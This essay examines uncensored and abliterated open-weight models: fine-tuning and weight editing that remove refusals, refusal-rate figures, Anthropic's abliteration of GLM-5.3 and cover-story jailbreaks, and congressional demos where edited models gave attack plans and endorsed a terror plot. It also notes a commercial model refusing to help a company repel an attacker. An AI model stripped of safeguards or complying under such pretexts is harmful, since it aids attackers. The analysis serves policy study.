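Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, released in 2025, combined Hartford's method, fine-tuning, with the newer one, orthogonalization, the kind of weight editing used in abliteration. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned it from the creator of Dolphin. Its makers started from a finished chat model by the French company Mistral instead of a base model. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), a listing on a marketplace for AI models, dates the model's release there to 9 July.

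Venice reported that the model refused 2.2% of requests. In November 2025 somebody ran Heretic on the Venice edition to reduce its refusals further. Featherless AI's *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition-heretic-2* (2025) lists 10 refusals in 100 before and 6 in 100 after, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Venice's 2.2% and the 10 in 100 could both be right, since a refusal rate depends on which requests the tester chooses. But 2.2% is a seller's figure for its own product, and it shouldn't be compared directly with Sokhansanj's averages, because the prompts were different.

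The model's makers also gave reasons that Hartford had not stressed in 2023. In their model card, which FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?* reproduces, they complain that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini control the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and can change or withdraw a model without warning, breaking software that businesses have built on it. This is a good reason to want an open-weight model but little reason to want one without refusals, because a business can keep a fixed copy of an ordinary open-weight model too.

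### What did the newer makers take from Hartford?

Later developers took abliteration from others, not from Hartford. The card for one of Labonne's models, copied in Hugging Face's *Daredevil-8B-abliterated*, credits the technique to Arditi, four collaborators and FailSpy. By the time of Dolphin's Venice edition, its makers were borrowing weight editing from this newer work.

The label "uncensored" remained in use. Labonne's card calls the result "an uncensored model" and suggests it for role-playing. Hartford's model names had helped popularize the term, so Heretic's users could offer their models to an audience that already knew what it meant, and to redistributors looking for models to compress. Community redistributors made 73 compressed copies of the Venice edition.

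The newer makers' reasons are harder to trace. Weidmann told NPR that AI models are tools and objected to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, which is close to what Hartford wrote in 2023. But Vicuna's users made similar complaints before Hartford published his essay, so Weidmann could have reached the same view without reading it.

Some makers kept using Hartford's technique. The account SicariusSicariiStuff has fine-tuned models on data without refusals since January 2024, and Garcia and colleagues still listed it among the top producers in 2026.

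## How have companies, platforms and lawmakers used these models in the debate over open weights?

By 2026, companies and lawmakers debating open weights mostly cited abliterated models rather than Hartford's. But the debate began before abliteration, and Hartford joined it in 2025, when the US government criticized a Chinese company's open models.

### What can a model do once its refusals are gone?

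In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for now. It recommended collecting evidence about the risks and preparing to act if they grew. NTIA focused on marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technology.

By this standard, a company should worry less about how often its model refuses than about what the model can do once someone removes the refusals. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and other OpenAI researchers went well beyond what makers of uncensored models usually do, training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking challenges and at biology tasks related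 to creating threats. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford later called the larger gpt-oss model "hilariously easy to jailbreak", meaning that users can easily trick it into answering requests it should refuse. Even if he is right, this doesn't undermine OpenAI's decision, which assumed that people would get past the refusals. A bigger problem with the marginal standard is that if every company compares its new model with the open models that already exist, each release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

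### Hartford's dispute with NIST

Hartford's essay mainly attacked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warns that the models' security shortcomings and censorship may endanger US national security. Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science".

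His best point is that DeepSeek's app sends whatever users type to servers in China, while a downloaded copy running on someone's own computer sends nothing. He accused NIST of conflating the two, and stressed that the agency had found no spyware or back doors in the weights.

Hartford is less convincing about safeguards. He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American ones, but attributes this to a smaller safety budget. He also complains that NIST left out other open models, although its American comparison models included gpt-oss. A smaller budget may excuse DeepSeek, but it makes no difference to anyone harmed by the model's answers. Running a model locally protects users from the developer but doesn't stop them from using the model to harm other people.

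Hartford advises businesses not to rely on a model's own refusals but to add a guard model, a separate model that screens both requests and replies. This is a practical version of his earlier layering argument, and it has the same gap, because someone running the model at home can leave the guard out.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

The dispute intensified in August 2026, when the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3. It published the weights about two weeks later. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic, which does not release its models' weights, followed on 29 September with a study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). The study concluded that the model's "lax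 safeguards" significantly increase the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors, and that defenders could benefit from the same capabilities.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers asked GLM-5.3 to build complete attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, and it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for a public release five months earlier, succeeded in 56.

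The researchers then abliterated GLM-5.3, using about $4,400 of computing. The original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, and the edited version refused 2% to 12%. Its score on science questions did not fall, unlike the benchmark scores of Labonne's early abliterated model. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200.

In a separate simulated test, the abliterated version complied every time, but the unedited model also complied 64% of the time when the testers claimed to be running a security exercise. Only the unedited model's result is good evidence that Z.ai was careless. Anyone with enough computing power can try abliteration on any open-weight model, so the abliterated version's result is an argument against open weights in general. The 64% rate also suggests that abliteration adds less than it first appears to, because an attacker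 with a plausible story could already get the original model to comply often.

Fasano and colleagues write that these attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. That is true, but the comparison is a little unfair. According to Vonk, outsiders could try only one of the three techniques, the cover story, on Claude, because the other two require access that Anthropic does not give. Vonk also notes that Z.ai says it spent the two weeks before releasing the weights on safety evaluation and hardening, which Anthropic's study does not mention.

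CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.3 looks less alarming. On one hacking benchmark the model scored 9.4%, against 44.4% for the best American model, and CAISI put it about four months behind overall. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, which came from comparing GLM-5.3 with a model that was already five months old. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports a similar delay for two other open models, which performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

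Vonk points out that Anthropic profits if people conclude that closed models are safer. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models. Nvidia also has money at stake, because it sells the chips that run these models and has bought Hugging Face.

Nathan Lambert replied that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The absence of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most urgent warnings, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

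### What did members of Congress see?

On 22 April 2026, the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) showed abliterated models to lawmakers in a closed-door demonstration. NCITE is a research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security supports. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a repost of a Politico article, describes the demonstration.

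NCITE had asked two models to plan an attack on celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, but the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. At the session, the committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer "in under three seconds". Representative Gabe Evans said the models had also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

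NCITE returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations. According to NCITE (2026), a congressional staffer who had just received a plan for a terrorist attack asked the model, "Should I do this?" It replied, "Yes, you should." Don Bacon, who represents Omaha, had not known about abliterated models before NCITE showed him one.

The demonstrations are good evidence that these models don't refuse, but not that the plans they produce would work. Neither NCITE nor Politico reports any check of the answers' accuracy or any comparison with search engine results. The nuclear example is probably the weakest, because the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the material. The staffer's exchange is more worrying. Samuel Hunter, who helps lead NCITE's research on the subject, told NPR, in the story WNYC carried, that he worried most about a model encouraging someone with no other social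 contact.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, disagrees that removing refusals makes a model malicious. "It turns a model into an answering machine," he told Stokel-Walker. "That's it." But the reply to the staffer went beyond answering, because it endorsed the attack. One exchange can't show how often this happens, or whether the model was just agreeing with its user, as ordinary chatbots sometimes do.

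Neither NCITE nor the committee mentions Hartford in these accounts, and in April the presenters concealed which models they were using. NCITE says that no abliterated models existed in 2023 and that more than 5,000 do now. This is correct for abliteration, but it leaves out Hartford's 2023 models, which NCITE would class as "uncensored". It defines uncensored models as less likely to refuse and abliterated models as having no guardrails. That distinction is too sharp, since Anthropic's abliterated GLM-5.3 still refused up to 12% of harmful requests.

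The members who spoke to reporters stressed how easy the models were to get. Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, said the easy access "increases the probability that the wrong person gets their hands on this". None of the members in these accounts proposed a specific rule for modified models.

### Selling a model that doesn't refuse

The day before NCITE's second visit, the startup Abliteration launched a commercial model built on GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for only a few days. The Taiwanese news report *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (SUN MEDIA, 2026) says the company markets the model for offensive hacking and security testing. Its likely customers are developers who find models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 too cautious.

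The company blocks its models from writing text about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and the models can't produce images or video. Hartford told 404 Media he wanted service providers to choose their own restrictions, and the company's approach resembles this, although it kept very few. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least watch for abuse and close accounts.

Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a "gray market" for companies that want jailbroken models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. According to SUN MEDIA, no federal policy at the time required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The Trump administration had introduced a voluntary framework for safety checks in August, but it did not cover open-source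 models.

### What does Hugging Face remove?

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker. The policy seems to allow general-purpose uncensored models such as Dolphin, since a model that has only lost its refusals wasn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. Lin and colleagues read the policy more strictly and treat uploading uncensored models as a violation. They write that Hugging Face doesn't restrict such uploads in advance and intervenes only when users report them.

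In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader's other abliterated GLM-5.3 was still available in November to users who accepted conditions on a form. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account's version of GLM-5.3 also stayed up, although its makers advertised it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware.

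Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. It may have acted on a single complaint. If it was enforcing a rule about a model's purpose, uploaders can easily evade that rule by renaming a model without changing what it does.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that mass distribution is a separate problem. So a takedown might still stop people who would download a finished model but wouldn't make one. This is plausible for small models, but less so for GLM-5.3, because anyone who can arrange the data-center hardware it needs can probably find a copy elsewhere.

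Andy Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about such models.

### How much misuse is there?

The study by Lin and colleagues has the most detail on criminal use. They examined 188 AI applications from online directories and found that 52 used uncensored models. They found 229 more on GitHub and 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Experienced forum users were teaching newcomers to build their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two commercial chatbots for criminals.

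Some of the 52 applications are not criminal services in the ordinary sense, because the study counts sexual role-play and sexual storytelling as cybercriminal, along with hacking and writing malicious code. Many people would agree with Hartford that erotic role-play is a legitimate use for adults. But the researchers also found applications that generated sexual material about children, which cannot be defended on the grounds of adult freedom. The total is hard to interpret because it includes both.

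10a Labs judged 25% of the GitHub applications explicitly malicious. That share is a better measure of bad intent, but neither study counted victims. WNYC adds an anecdote from a cybercrime forum, where one user wanted to use AI for scam calls and another recommended Heretic. All this is strong evidence that criminals want these models and build things with them, but only weakly indicates how much extra crime results.

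The evidence for beneficial uses is no better. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told NPR that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter said the police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks, but neither gave numbers.

The best example comes from Hugging Face, which turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 in July 2026 after a commercial model refused to help it fight off an attacker, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A refusal during an attack is much more serious than a refusal to give a recipe for spicy mayo. But GLM-5.2 has its own safeguards, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called "mixed", so the episode is a stronger argument for open models and models that refuse less than for removing refusals altogether.

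### Who gets a model without refusals?

Weidmann's main argument, as he told NPR, is that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". Hartford made a similar argument in his essay on DeepSeek, where he wrote that the dispute was about who gets to build, share and understand these tools. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, also considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America.

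Weidmann is right that access is unequal. OpenAI and Anthropic make organizations register before using their models that are best at hacking, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. But that doesn't mean everyone should have the same access, because a few months' lead lets defenders fix flaws before attackers can find them. Anthropic reports that its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities this way. The power argument is stronger against a permanent restriction than against a temporary one.

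The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a middle position. According to WNYC's summary, developers should test models for potential harm before release, and hosting platforms can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. The report also concedes that features useful in medicine or research can be used for harm, and that legitimate and malicious uses are hard to tell apart once the weights are public. Hugging Face's inconsistent removals illustrate that difficulty.

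Weidmann is already preparing to keep Heretic available in case platforms start taking down abliterated models. Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should put more effort into securing government and private computer systems. That approach makes sense for hacking, where defenders can fix the flaws a model finds, but it helps much less with biological weapons, because defenders can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way.

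Early research suggests a different approach to biological weapons, which is to remove material about making them from a model's training data. Unlike Hartford's filtering, this limits what the model can reveal about them even after someone removes its refusals.
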